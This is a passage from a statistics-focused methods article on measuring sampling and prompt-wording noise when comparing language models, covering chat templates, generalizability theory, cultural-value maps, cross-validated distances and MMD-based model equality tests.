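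The hidden text seems to have changed since then. In August 2025, *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted an instruction to avoid heavy formatting. A later post in the thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quoted a version for GPT-5.2 that also included instructions to engage warmly and honestly and to avoid flattery. These are users' reports, not official documents, but an instruction to be warm and honest could directly affect answers to questions about honesty or kindness.

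If only one company's models receive such text, it can put them in a separate branch. Giving every model the same visible system prompt doesn't remove the added text. Wang and Zhang confirmed that the system prompts and response headers in their study were empty, but text added on a provider's servers may not appear in either. The date also changes the input from day to day, even if the analyst changes nothing.

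An analyst can quickly check for hidden text by asking each model for today's date in a new conversation. A correct answer means that something other than the weights supplied the date, though a wrong answer doesn't rule out other hidden text. The analyst can also add the suspected text to the system prompts of the other companies' models and repeat the grouping. If those models move toward the supposed branch, the text explains at least part of the grouping.

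### Base models and chat models

A *base model* has learned only to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to answer messages. Analysts usually give templates only to chat models, so chat models receive extra input that base models don't. A tree can then split into base and chat branches even when a chat model was trained directly from one of the base models.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how much of this difference comes from the template. The study used eight pairs of base and chat models with up to nine billion parameters, and ran each chat model with and without its template. Each model answered ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself, ten times each. Another language model recorded whether the replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model" or a claim to have feelings or experiences.

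| Type of reply | Base model | Chat model without template | Chat model with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Base models and templated chat models differed by 41 percentage points in their rate of disclaimers. The template accounted for 17 of these points and the weights for 24. Chat training raised the rate of claims of experience and the template lowered it, so the usual comparison shows only a small difference, 5.5% against 1%. Maczan didn't run base models with a template, so the study can't show whether it would have affected them in the same way.

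Results for individual models include both kinds of false grouping. Gemma 2 9B gave disclaimers 75% of the time with its chat template and 52% without it. Llama 3.1 8B gave them 52% of the time with its template. On this measure, Gemma without a template matched Llama with one, but differed by 23 points from the same Gemma weights with a template. Questions about the model's own nature are probably an extreme case, since factual questions produced almost no self-reference in any condition.

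Wu and colleagues tested whether chat templates make related models harder to identify. They took 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart using the models' answers. They ran the chat models once with templates and once with raw prompts, while base models always received raw prompts. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with each of three programs for turning answers into numbers.

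| Embedding program | With templates | Without templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| MPNet | 0.932 | 0.958 |
| BGE | 0.934 | 0.945 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that leaving out templates gives a fairer comparison when a study includes both kinds of model. Their reasoning is sound, because every model then receives the same input. But the measured benefit is uncertain. Accuracy varied by about 0.05 between repeated runs, and the test set was a fifth of 166 pairs, or about 33, so a single pair changes accuracy by three percentage points. All the improvements are smaller than that. The three programs also processed answers from the same models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The test does show that the classifier could identify most related pairs with or without templates.

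### Choosing wordings

It is best to write the wordings before seeing any answers, and to use more than one writer. *Knowledge After Collapse* did both, so the researchers couldn't favour wordings that gave a striking result. If a language model writes the paraphrases, it should be one that isn't being tested. Tosato and colleagues used Qwen3 235B, which they also tested. Two of them checked and improved its paraphrases, but a model may still answer more consistently when the phrasing is its own.

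Researchers can check whether two wordings are equivalent by listing every situation the question could describe and noting what each wording specifies or leaves open about it. Wang and Zhang made such a table for their dilemma, but they treated an exact tie as settled in both wordings. The next step is to compare emphasis, since two prompts can agree in every situation and still draw attention to different outcomes. It also helps to ask people who don't know the study's purpose whether they would ever answer the two versions differently.

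Every model should get the same wordings, with the samples divided among them. For example, 32 samples cover eight wordings, with two samples for each of the two orders of the options. Each question should also be asked in a new conversation, because Tosato and colleagues found that the order of questions mattered only when the models' earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

After testing, averaging each wording's effect over all models gives an estimate of the shared part, and subtracting it leaves the part specific to each model. A wording with a large shared effect is worth checking because it may differ in meaning from the others. If the check finds no difference, it is better to keep the wording, since dropping wordings because of their results would undo the benefit of fixing them in advance. If many models score 0% or 100% under one wording, their agreement there is weak evidence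 that they are alike.

### Native templates or one common format

Native templates are the better choice when every model is a chat model and the study concerns opinions or values. Developers train the models on these templates, and people use the models through them. A single common format would match some models' training better than others', which would create a model-specific effect. The analyst should still supply the same system prompt to every model. In many templates this replaces a default system prompt, such as Dream's, and the analyst can confirm this by printing the final string.

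A common raw format makes more sense when the tree includes base models or when the goal is to trace ancestry. Short passages like those in PhyloLM don't have to be framed as a conversation, and every open-weight model can continue them. However, a chat model may behave on raw text in ways its users never see, so the resulting groups are weak evidence of its values in normal use.

Commercial chat services generally apply their own templates, so a study that includes them can't use raw text throughout. Running the open-weight models on raw text and the commercial ones through their services would separate the models in the tree by how they were accessed. An analyst who needs both kinds should use native templates and leave out the base models. The analyst can then check for format effects by also running the open-weight chat models on raw text. If a model with its template is closer to other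 templated models than to its own raw version, the format is affecting the grouping more than the weights are.

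## Measuring variance within each model first

A model's answers still vary after the analyst has chosen the decoding settings, templates and wordings, so the analyst should measure how much each model's answers vary before comparing models.

### A crossed design

In a *crossed design*, every model answers every item under the same P wordings, with R samples of each wording. Twenty models, 100 items, ten wordings and two samples make 40,000 requests, or 2,000 per model. The analyst scores each answer as a number and treats it as a sum of parts:

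**answer = shared part + model + model × item + model × wording + model × item × wording + sampling.**

The shared part is the effect that an item or wording has equally on all models, so it cancels when the analyst compares two models. The other parts are specific to each model.

| Part | Example | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | One model gives higher ratings than the others on every item | Signal |
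| Model × item | One model likes tea more than the others do, but likes cities less | Signal |
| Model × wording | "Would you rather" raises one model's ratings on every item | Noise |
| Model × item × wording | "Would you rather" moves one model toward tea but leaves its other answers alone | Noise |
| Sampling | One model answers the same wording differently the second time | Noise |

"Signal" means only that the difference would reappear with new wordings and new samples. A model's tendency to choose the second option would count as signal if the options always appeared in the same order.

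If every item has its own paraphrases, the analyst can't separate the two parts of the variance due to wording. The analyst doesn't need to separate them when measuring a distance between profiles, because both parts add to it.

Let S be the combined variance of the two signal parts, W that of the two wording parts, and E the variance from sampling. Averaging over P wordings divides W by P, and averaging over all the samples divides E by P × R. This gives

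**reliability = S / (S + W/P + E/(P × R)).**

Reliability is the share of the variance between models' measured answers that comes from real differences between the models. It is also the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same models on one item. The formula comes from *generalizability theory*, which educational testing researchers developed for exams. Here, models correspond to students and prompt wordings correspond to examiners.

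### Why a single run can't measure its own noise

A model that answers "tea" once might give that answer every time or half the time. Adding items doesn't show which, because answers to different items differ for reasons other than noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) states formally that, when a language model marks a benchmark, one run of each combination isn't enough to separate the most specific interaction from random variation.

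Although *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 essay scores, it had only one for each combination of student, task and scoring software, so it had to treat the interaction among all three as error.

| Wordings | Samples of each | Noise the analyst can estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | None |
| One | Several | Sampling noise only |
| Several | One | Wording and sampling noise added together |
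| Several | Two or more | Each kind separately |

Many studies that report error bars repeat one prompt several times. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, this measures the randomness of the sampler and holds the phrasing fixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) instead altered the prompts and ran each one once, so it describes its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

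Repeated requests may also fail to produce new samples. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models returned stored replies, so 99.8% of the repeats were initially identical and the sampling noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed because the study had logged the identifier of every response. An analyst who finds a model perfectly consistent at a normal temperature should check these identifiers before trusting the result.

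### Dividing twenty calls

Suppose an analyst can make at most 20 calls per item for each model, and S is 0.04, W is 0.03 and E is 0.10. The table shows the reliability of several ways to divide the calls.

| Wordings | Samples of each | Remaining wording noise | Remaining sampling noise | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0300 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0150 | 0.005 | 0.67 |
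| 5 | 4 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0030 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.86 |

Every row uses the same total number of samples, so the sampling noise stays the same and only the wording noise changes. With one wording, even unlimited samples would give a reliability of only 0.57. Four wordings sampled once each would give nearly the same reliability (0.55) with only four calls.

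The analyst who uses one wording will also overestimate reliability. The models' measured answers will have a variance of 0.075, and repeated sampling will identify only 0.005 of that as noise. The analyst will attribute the other 0.07 to differences between the models and report a reliability of 0.93, although the true figure is 0.53.

Sampling twenty wordings once each gives the best result, but it doesn't let the analyst separate the two kinds of noise. Anand likewise found that running each combination once was the best use of every budget examined. A sensible compromise is a small pilot with two or more samples of each wording, followed by a main study that uses most of its calls on new wordings. If the study also reverses the order of the options, the pilot needs two samples of each wording in each order. Otherwise the order effect will look like sampling noise.

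The gain from extra wordings depends on how much the wording matters. If W were 0.003 instead of 0.03, one wording would give 0.83 and twenty would give 0.89. For example, Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while the choice of questions accounted for about 80%.

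Hung's comparison of five question formats is at the other extreme. The reliability of a model's profile was 0.051 for one format sampled once and 0.348 for the whole study, which sampled each format five times. Hung projects that doubling the samples per format would raise reliability only to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Ten formats sampled once each would match the study's reliability with 10 calls per outcome instead of 25. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats, but Hung counts only four families of format in the published work. These formats differ far more than paraphrases do, so a study of paraphrases should need fewer variants.

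Adding items can't replace adding wordings when one wording affects every item. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied a measurement of models' internals, using items placed inside a standard surrounding text, or *wrapper*. With one wrapper and one set of items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised it to 0.021, and unlimited wrappers to 0.541.

### Estimating each part

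The estimation starts with the repeated samples. Suppose one model answers the tea item twice in each of ten wordings. It chooses tea both times in four wordings, coffee both times in two, and one of each in the other four.

1. **Sampling noise.** With tea scored as 1 and coffee as 0, a pair of different answers has a variance of 0.5 and a matching pair has a variance of 0. Four of the ten pairs differ, so the estimate of E is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
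2. **Wording noise.** The averages for the ten wordings are 1 four times, 0.5 four times and 0 twice, and their variance is 0.156. Sampling noise contributes 0.20/2 = 0.10 of this, which leaves 0.056 for wording.
3. **Noise in the final average.** The variance of the ten averages, divided by ten, is 0.0156. The model's overall tea frequency of 0.6 therefore has a standard error of about 0.12.

The third step doesn't require separating the two kinds of noise, so an analyst with only one sample of each wording can still carry it out. Separating them helps the analyst decide how to divide the calls next time.

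These figures also include the part of each wording's effect that all models share. The analyst removes it by subtracting each wording's average across models before the second step. One item gives only a rough estimate, so the analyst repeats the calculation for every item and averages the variances.

Estimating a model's noise question by question is much more precise than comparing total scores from repeated runs. Wang simulated a model that answers 100 questions five times, with an even chance of being right each time. The estimate based on the variance of the five total scores varied about 500 times as much as the estimate that combined the variances on each question, because it used five numbers instead of 500. The question-by-question method works only if the random draws for different questions are independent, as they normally are for sampling.

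Subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate when the true value is close to zero. Hung set negative estimates to zero, which is the usual practice. Anand did the same when reporting shares, but kept the negative values when calculating the total error because rounding them up to zero could bias it. Messing used a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates all the parts together and avoids negative values but takes longer to compute. A zero from either method means that the study couldn't distinguish that part of the variance from noise.

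Signal (the variance between models) is often harder to estimate than noise (the variance within each model), because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of models. With 42 systems, Anand's estimate of the variance between them had an uncertainty of more than 100%. Anand knew the smallest difference the benchmark could detect to within about 7%, because it depends only on noise. The noise is therefore worth reporting in its original units, along with the reliability.

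Treating wordings as random draws also assumes that they mean the same thing. Messing requires them to keep the task, content, answer format and amount of reasoning constant. In the MMLU test, a fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching an answer, so Messing excluded the prompt. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%, and an analyst might have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to wording.

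Messing's other results show that error bars are too narrow when they leave out sources of variation such as prompt wording. For Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one prompt and one marking model. With 2,000 matches, these intervals contained the correct value only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 matches, because adding matches narrows the interval around the result for one particular prompt and marker. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, intervals based only on reruns separated four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. None of the pairs remained separate once Messing allowed for differences between the programs that supply a model's tools and instructions.

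### Single answers and averages

A model's average over many items can be stable even when its individual answers aren't. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found three questionnaire items that models had answered twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched 70.5% of the time and had a correlation of 0.55. For 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the correlation between models' averages was 0.915.

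Personality scores can be even steadier. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' scores on five traits correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. This is good evidence that repeated sampling barely changes such scores, though it doesn't show whether new wordings would.

The correlation of 0.55 is a better guide than 0.915 for distances, because distances depend on individual answers. Grouping models by a few average scores reduces noise but loses any disagreements that cancel within an average.

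### Twelve models on a cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes based on how their residents answer value surveys. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Researchers have put language models on the same map and inferred which cultures the models resemble. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested how precise these positions are.

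They gave twelve models ten questions on subjects such as happiness, trust, God and abortion, and calibrated the map with data from 88 countries. Each model answered them under 30 system prompts. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". To measure sampling noise, they also ran the first neutral prompt with ten *seeds*, numbers that fix the random draws.

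For every model and question, they calculated

**noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models,**

where each spread is a standard deviation and the last uses the models' average answers. Three of the 120 combinations had too few answers because of refusals. In 49 of the other 117 (42%), the ratio was above 1, which means the noise exceeded the signal. The median was 0.87, and 14 combinations were above 2. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, on abortion.

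The ratio adds standard deviations, which Nguyen and Ahmad chose deliberately as an upper bound on the noise. When errors are independent, their variances add instead, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, not 7. Recalculating the ratio this way from their published figures gives about 37 combinations above 1, or 32%.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1 | Above 1 with variances added |
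| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 | 3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
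| Yi 6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 8 |

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, which is more than the distance between about two-fifths of the pairs of models under the neutral tone. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11 units. Mistral's shift may be partly due to missing answers, since it gave usable answers about God and about abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts.

All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map did fall in its self-expressive half, as earlier studies had found. The map is therefore much more reliable for showing which half a model is in than for identifying its nearest neighbour.

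### How far to trust the ratio

Adding standard deviations overstates the noise, but the ratio can also overstate the signal. The models' average answers still contain some noise, which increases the spread between models. AceGPT's average answer about God, for example, comes from only four usable answers across the 30 prompts. Including very noisy models can make all the others look more reliable.

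Nguyen and Ahmad also didn't measure sampling noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any question, because Anthropic's service doesn't let users set a seed. They acknowledge that this makes Claude's ratios lower bounds. But a seed only makes a random draw repeatable, so they could have measured the noise by sending the same request ten times at an ordinary temperature.

The open-weight models ran at temperature 0 for the 30 prompts and at temperature 1 for the ten seeds, so their ratios combine noise from two configurations. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ran at their default temperature throughout. They answered each prompt once, so their spread across prompts already includes sampling noise, and the ratio counts that noise twice.

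The system prompts also changed how the model should answer and who it should pretend to be, so they were not paraphrases, even though the question stayed the same. A model told to "be bold" may reasonably give a different opinion from one told nothing. Part of the effect was also shared across models and would cancel when comparing them. For example, the combative tone moved the average model by 0.51 units toward secular-rational values.

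Finally, the ratio describes one answer to one prompt, while each position on the map is an average over ten prompts. If those ten were independent draws, averaging would reduce the wording noise by a factor of about three. They probably aren't, because "a typical person" and "a typical individual" hardly differ, and all ten have the same tone. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* combined six versions of one part of a wrapper with six of another, and treating the 36 resulting wrappers as independent draws raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629. The 30 prompts on the cultural map likewise include only three tones, so they provide much less evidence about tone than 30 independent prompts would.

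The study is good evidence that a model's position measured from a single prompt can be badly wrong, and that the size of the error varies greatly between models. The 42% figure is much less certain. It also may not apply to current commercial models, because nine of the twelve models in the study have eight billion parameters or fewer.

### Originality and number of ideas

The shares of variance can differ greatly between outcomes, even within one experiment. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for ways to use a plastic bottle. They sampled each model 100 times on each of ten prompts, for 12,000 replies in all. They used a scoring program to rate how original the ideas were, and counted the number of ideas in each reply.

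| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompts mattered more for originality because several of them asked for it. One told the model to be bold and weird, another to avoid generic ideas, and a third that it was the most creative person on the planet. None asked for a particular number of ideas. Minor variations, such as rewording the request or adding spelling mistakes, barely changed the scores. The variance of the average originality scores across the basic prompt and its four minor variations was about a seventh of the variance across all ten prompts. A study that used only paraphrases would have found that prompts explained a much smaller share of the variance in originality.

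The prompt's 36.4% share of the variance also matters less for grouping because the prompt's main effect shifts all models' scores alike. The remaining noise comes from the interaction between model and prompt and from variation among repeated samples. With one prompt and one sample, the reliability would be 40.9/(40.9 + 12.1 + 10.6), or 0.64, for originality and 0.54 for the number of ideas. But the experiment used only one item, a plastic bottle, so some of the variance attributed to the models may be specific to that item.

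The percentages also depend on which models are in the study. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per reply and Mistral Nemo about 11, which helps explain why the choice of model explained so much of the variance. Anand found that differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but only 2.8% among ten current frontier models. Adding a few very unusual models to a study raises its reliability without making any measurement more accurate. A high figure for a varied set therefore doesn't show that the study can distinguish closely related models.

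### Reporting noise for each model

A standard deviation pooled across models may not describe any of them. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, the number of ideas given in reply to the basic prompt had a standard deviation of 132 for GPT 5.1 and 1.5 for Mistral Nemo. Pooling the variances of all twelve models gives a standard deviation of about 44, and GPT 5.1 contributes three-quarters of the pooled variance. An analyst who used 44 for every model would understate GPT 5.1's standard deviation by a factor of three and overstate Mistral Nemo's by a factor of nearly 30.

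A model's noise increases its distance from every other model, so GPT 5.1 could then be mistaken for a real outlier, and real differences between consistent models could look like chance.

Sensitivity to prompts varies just as much across models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality under all ten prompts. Grok 4.1 ranked first under the prompt about the most creative person and eleventh under the one that asked for step-by-step thinking. Any one of the prompts would have placed Gemini near the top, but Grok's rank would have depended on which one was used.

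Each model's noise needs to be measured, even when the model's family and size are known. On the cultural map, GPT-4o had a median ratio of 1.14 and GPT-4o mini had one of 0.00, although OpenAI made both and Nguyen and Ahmad tested them in the same way. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have phrased its answers in more varied ways that their program misread, but they have no direct evidence for this.

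Low noise on a question doesn't guarantee that every model answers it consistently. The question about homosexuality had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because several models usually gave the highest rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating from its first one under 25 of the other 29 prompts.

A crossed design usually provides enough data to report each model separately. With 100 items, ten wordings and two samples, each model has 1,000 pairs of repeated answers for estimating its sampling noise. A useful table lists each model's sampling variance, wording variance and share of missing answers. Missing answers need their own column because refusals have no variance to measure. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded those combinations of model and question because recording zero noise would have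 made them look perfectly reliable.

A similar table for the items would also be useful. In Hung's study, the reliability of individual outcomes ranged from 0.894 for human oversight to zero for four others, including the deletion of a model's weights. A grouping based on human oversight might reappear with new formats, but one based on the other four outcomes probably wouldn't.

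## Distances and tests that allow for noise

After measuring the noise in each model's answers, an analyst can allow for it when comparing models. The simplest way is to report the noise beside the distances. With more data, the analyst can also remove it from the distances or test whether two models differ at all.

### Self-distances

A *replicate set* is an independent collection of samples and wordings for one model. A model's *self-distance* is the distance between two of its replicate sets.

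Suppose models X, Y and Z choose tea with probabilities 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, all the other items are like this one, and each replicate set has five samples per item. The noise-floor formula gives these expected squared distances, with the self-distances on the diagonal:

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.228 |
| Y | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| Z | 0.228 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

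The distances don't show that Y is closer to X than to Z, because Y is as far from itself as it is from X, and Z is as far from itself as it is from Y. Without these self-distances, which are on the diagonal, a reader would conclude that Y is closer to X.

A self-distance is a fair baseline only if it uses as many samples as the distances it is compared with. Splitting ten samples into two sets of five gives the self-distance for five samples, which is twice the noise floor for ten. A self-distance also includes only the noise that differs between the two sets. If the analyst collects both sets on the same afternoon with the same prompt wording, it leaves out the effects of wording and of changes on the provider's servers.

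### Subtracting the noise floor

The average of two models' self-distances estimates the noise in the squared distance between them. For X and Y the average is (0.038 + 0.128)/2 = 0.083, and subtracting it from their measured squared distance, also 0.128, leaves a true squared distance of 0.045. The same calculation gives 0.125 for X and Z, and 0.020 for Y and Z, so Y's true nearest neighbour is Z.

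An analyst with only one set of repeated samples per model can estimate the noise from those samples. If a model gives each answer with frequency f in n samples, its sampling noise adds about (1 − Σf²)/(n − 1) to its squared distance from any other model. Suppose one model chooses tea in seven of ten samples and another in nine of ten. The observed squared distance is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The noise terms are 0.42/9 and 0.18/9, or about 0.047 and 0.020. Subtracting them leaves 0.013, so sampling noise accounts for most of the apparent difference.

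This formula covers only sampling noise. If the profile averages several wordings, the analyst should remove the effects that all models share, then use the variance of the average across wordings instead. For an item with two options, the analyst should subtract twice that variance for each model, because the frequencies of both options vary.

The correction matters most when noise floors differ between models. As *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) points out, analysts can ignore a bias that is the same for every distance if they use correlations, which don't depend on the average distance. Subtracting one pooled noise floor from every distance doesn't change their ranking either, so the analyst needs a separate estimate of the noise floor for each model.

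Subtracting the self-distance corrects for noise only when distances are squared. With absolute gaps, noise adds the most when two models are identical. When they are far apart, it adds almost nothing because errors in both directions cancel, so subtracting the full self-distance would make large gaps too small.

### Cross-validated distances

A *cross-validated distance* removes the noise without estimating it. The analyst measures the difference between two models in one replicate set, multiplies it by the same difference in another set, and sums over all answers and items:

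**Σ(x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂),**

where x and y are the two models' frequencies for an answer and the subscripts show which set they come from.

To see why this works, let δ be the true difference on one answer, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two sets. The product is

(δ + e₁)(δ + e₂) = δ² + δe₁ + δe₂ + e₁e₂.

If the errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms also average zero, leaving δ². Squaring a difference from a single set would also leave the average of e₁², which causes the noise floor.

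The estimate can be negative. Suppose X chooses tea 90% of the time in the first set and 70% in the second, while Y chooses it 60% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, and the sum over tea and coffee is 2 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.06. X chose tea more often than Y in the first set but less often in the second, so there is no evidence of a consistent difference. If two models are identical, the estimates fall evenly on both sides of zero. Replacing the negative estimates with zero would bring back the upward bias, so the analyst should keep them at least until they have been averaged over items.

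*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes that a measure with negative values is no longer a distance in the mathematical sense. It adds that the bias in ordinary distances matters only when comparing their relative sizes or testing them against zero. The bias therefore matters when building a tree, which depends on relative sizes.

The method comes from brain imaging. In *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, Caplette and Lippé (2026) prove that the cross-validated squared distance equals the average distance between different models (experimental conditions, in their case) in different sets minus the average self-distance. Cross-validation is therefore a form of noise-floor subtraction. In the example above, X in either set is 0.02 from Y in the other, and both self-distances are 0.08, so the result is again 0.02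 − 0.08 = −0.06.

Caplette and Lippé recommend a variant that also includes the distances between X and Y within each set. It was slightly more reliable on their brain recordings and more accurate in simulations. But it assumes that errors in the same set are no more closely related than errors in different sets, which isn't true if each set has its own wordings. If two identical models choose tea 60% of the time with the first set's wording and 80% with the second's, the ordinary formula correctly gives zero, while the variant gives −0.04. The ordinary formula is therefore the better choice when the wording changes between sets.

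Using different wordings in the two sets still helps. Suppose X and Y have the same preferences on average, but one wording raises X's tea frequency by 0.2 and leaves Y's unchanged. If both sets use that wording, the difference is 0.2 in each and the result is 0.08, even with unlimited samples. If the sets use different wordings, the effects are independent and their product averages zero. Effects that are the same in both sets still count as distance, so cross-validation can't correct for differences in temperature, template or system prompt between models.

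Removing the bias makes the estimates less precise. According to *Comparing representational geometries*, using M sets multiplies the variance by M/(M − 1), which doubles it with two sets but raises it by only 11% with ten. A study with ten wordings can treat each wording as a set and average the products over all 45 pairs.

Correlations and cosine similarities, such as those in *Utility Engineering*, are harder to correct. Noise pulls a correlation toward zero, and Caplette and Lippé say that removing this bias completely requires a model of the noise. They found that averaging repeated measurements before calculating the correlation is much more accurate than averaging many noisy correlations.

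### Nei's 1978 correction

PhyloLM measures relatedness with Nei's similarity. With few samples, this similarity is too low because the sums of squared frequencies in its denominator are too large. Nei gave a correction for genetic data in *Estimation of average heterozygosity and genetic distance* (1978). An orangutan study, *Short Tandem Repeats as a High-Resolution Marker*, uses part of this correction. It multiplies the observed genetic diversity, 1 − Σf², by 2n/(2n − 1), where n is the number of animals and 2n is the number of gene copies, since each animal carries two.

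A language model's sample is like a single copy, so the factor becomes n/(n − 1). The corrected sum of squares is then

**(nΣf² − 1)/(n − 1).**

With eight samples per context, the earlier model with a Σp² of 0.2 had an observed sum of squares of 0.3 and a similarity to itself of 0.67. Its genetic distance from itself was therefore −log 0.67, or about 0.41. The corrected sum is (8 × 0.3 − 1)/7 = 0.2, which returns the similarity to 1 and the distance to 0.

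The analyst should sum over all contexts before dividing, because the correction for a single context is very noisy. With one sample per context, the formula becomes 0/0, so the correction is undefined. Corrected similarities can also exceed 1 by chance, which gives a negative distance.

Nei also found that a few individuals are enough to estimate the genetic distance between two species if the distance is large and neither species is very diverse. Similarly, a few samples should be enough to estimate the distance between near-deterministic models from different families, but closely related models with varied answers need many more.

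### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two sets of answers using a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

Unlike the unbiased form, the biased form includes each answer's comparison with itself. The earlier models that chose tea in seven and nine of ten samples can illustrate the difference, with a kernel that gives 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

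| | Biased | Unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity within the first model | 58/100 = 0.580 | 48/90 = 0.533 |
| Similarity within the second model | 82/100 = 0.820 | 72/90 = 0.800 |
| Similarity between the models | 66/100 = 0.660 | 66/100 = 0.660 |
| Squared MMD | 0.080 | 0.013 |

These results match those from before and after subtracting the noise floor, because the two calculations are identical with this kernel. MMD has the advantage that it can use other kernels to compare long texts that never match exactly.

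The choice between the biased and unbiased forms matters less for a test than for a distance. A test compares its result with values that have nearly the same bias, whereas a tree compares distances between pairs of models, and the bias may differ from pair to pair. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses the unbiased form for its test but says that the biased one would be very similar.

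If refusals leave one model with fewer answers, the analyst can still use the unbiased form by dividing each model's total by that model's number of pairs. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) also describes a simpler version for equal sample sizes, but the result of that version depends on the order of the samples.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies were serving the models they advertised. The *null hypothesis* is that the company's service gives each possible reply to every test prompt with the same probability as a trusted reference copy. The alternative is that at least one of these probabilities differs.

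Their kernel compares only replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (or character, when the models divide text differently). For example, "hot tea" and "hot coffee" match at one of two words. The kernel is fast to compute, but it ignores how words combine. Suppose one model replies "hot tea" half the time and "iced coffee" half the time, while another splits its replies evenly between "hot coffee" and "iced tea". The two models use each word equally often at each position, so the true MMD between them is zero even though they never give the same reply.

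The researchers then needed to know how large an MMD could arise by chance. In their main experiments, they repeatedly drew two sets of replies from the reference copy and calculated the MMD between them. They also describe a *permutation procedure* that needs no extra samples:

1. Calculate the MMD between the two sets of replies.
2. Pool the replies, shuffle them, divide them into two new sets and calculate the MMD again.
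3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The *p-value* is the share of shuffled results at least as large as the original.

If one model answers "tea" three times and another answers "coffee" three times, a permutation test has 20 ways to divide the six answers into two sets of three. Two of them separate tea from coffee completely, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and even the largest possible difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With four answers each, the p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.03. An analyst who took a fixed number of samples per item should shuffle answers only within each item.

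A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured it with 25 Wikipedia passages for the models to continue and an average of ten samples per passage. The alternatives were models compressed to fewer bits, or *watermarked* by adding a hidden statistical pattern to their text. The median power was 77.4%, but it varied a lot:

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit |
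| --- | --- | --- | --- |
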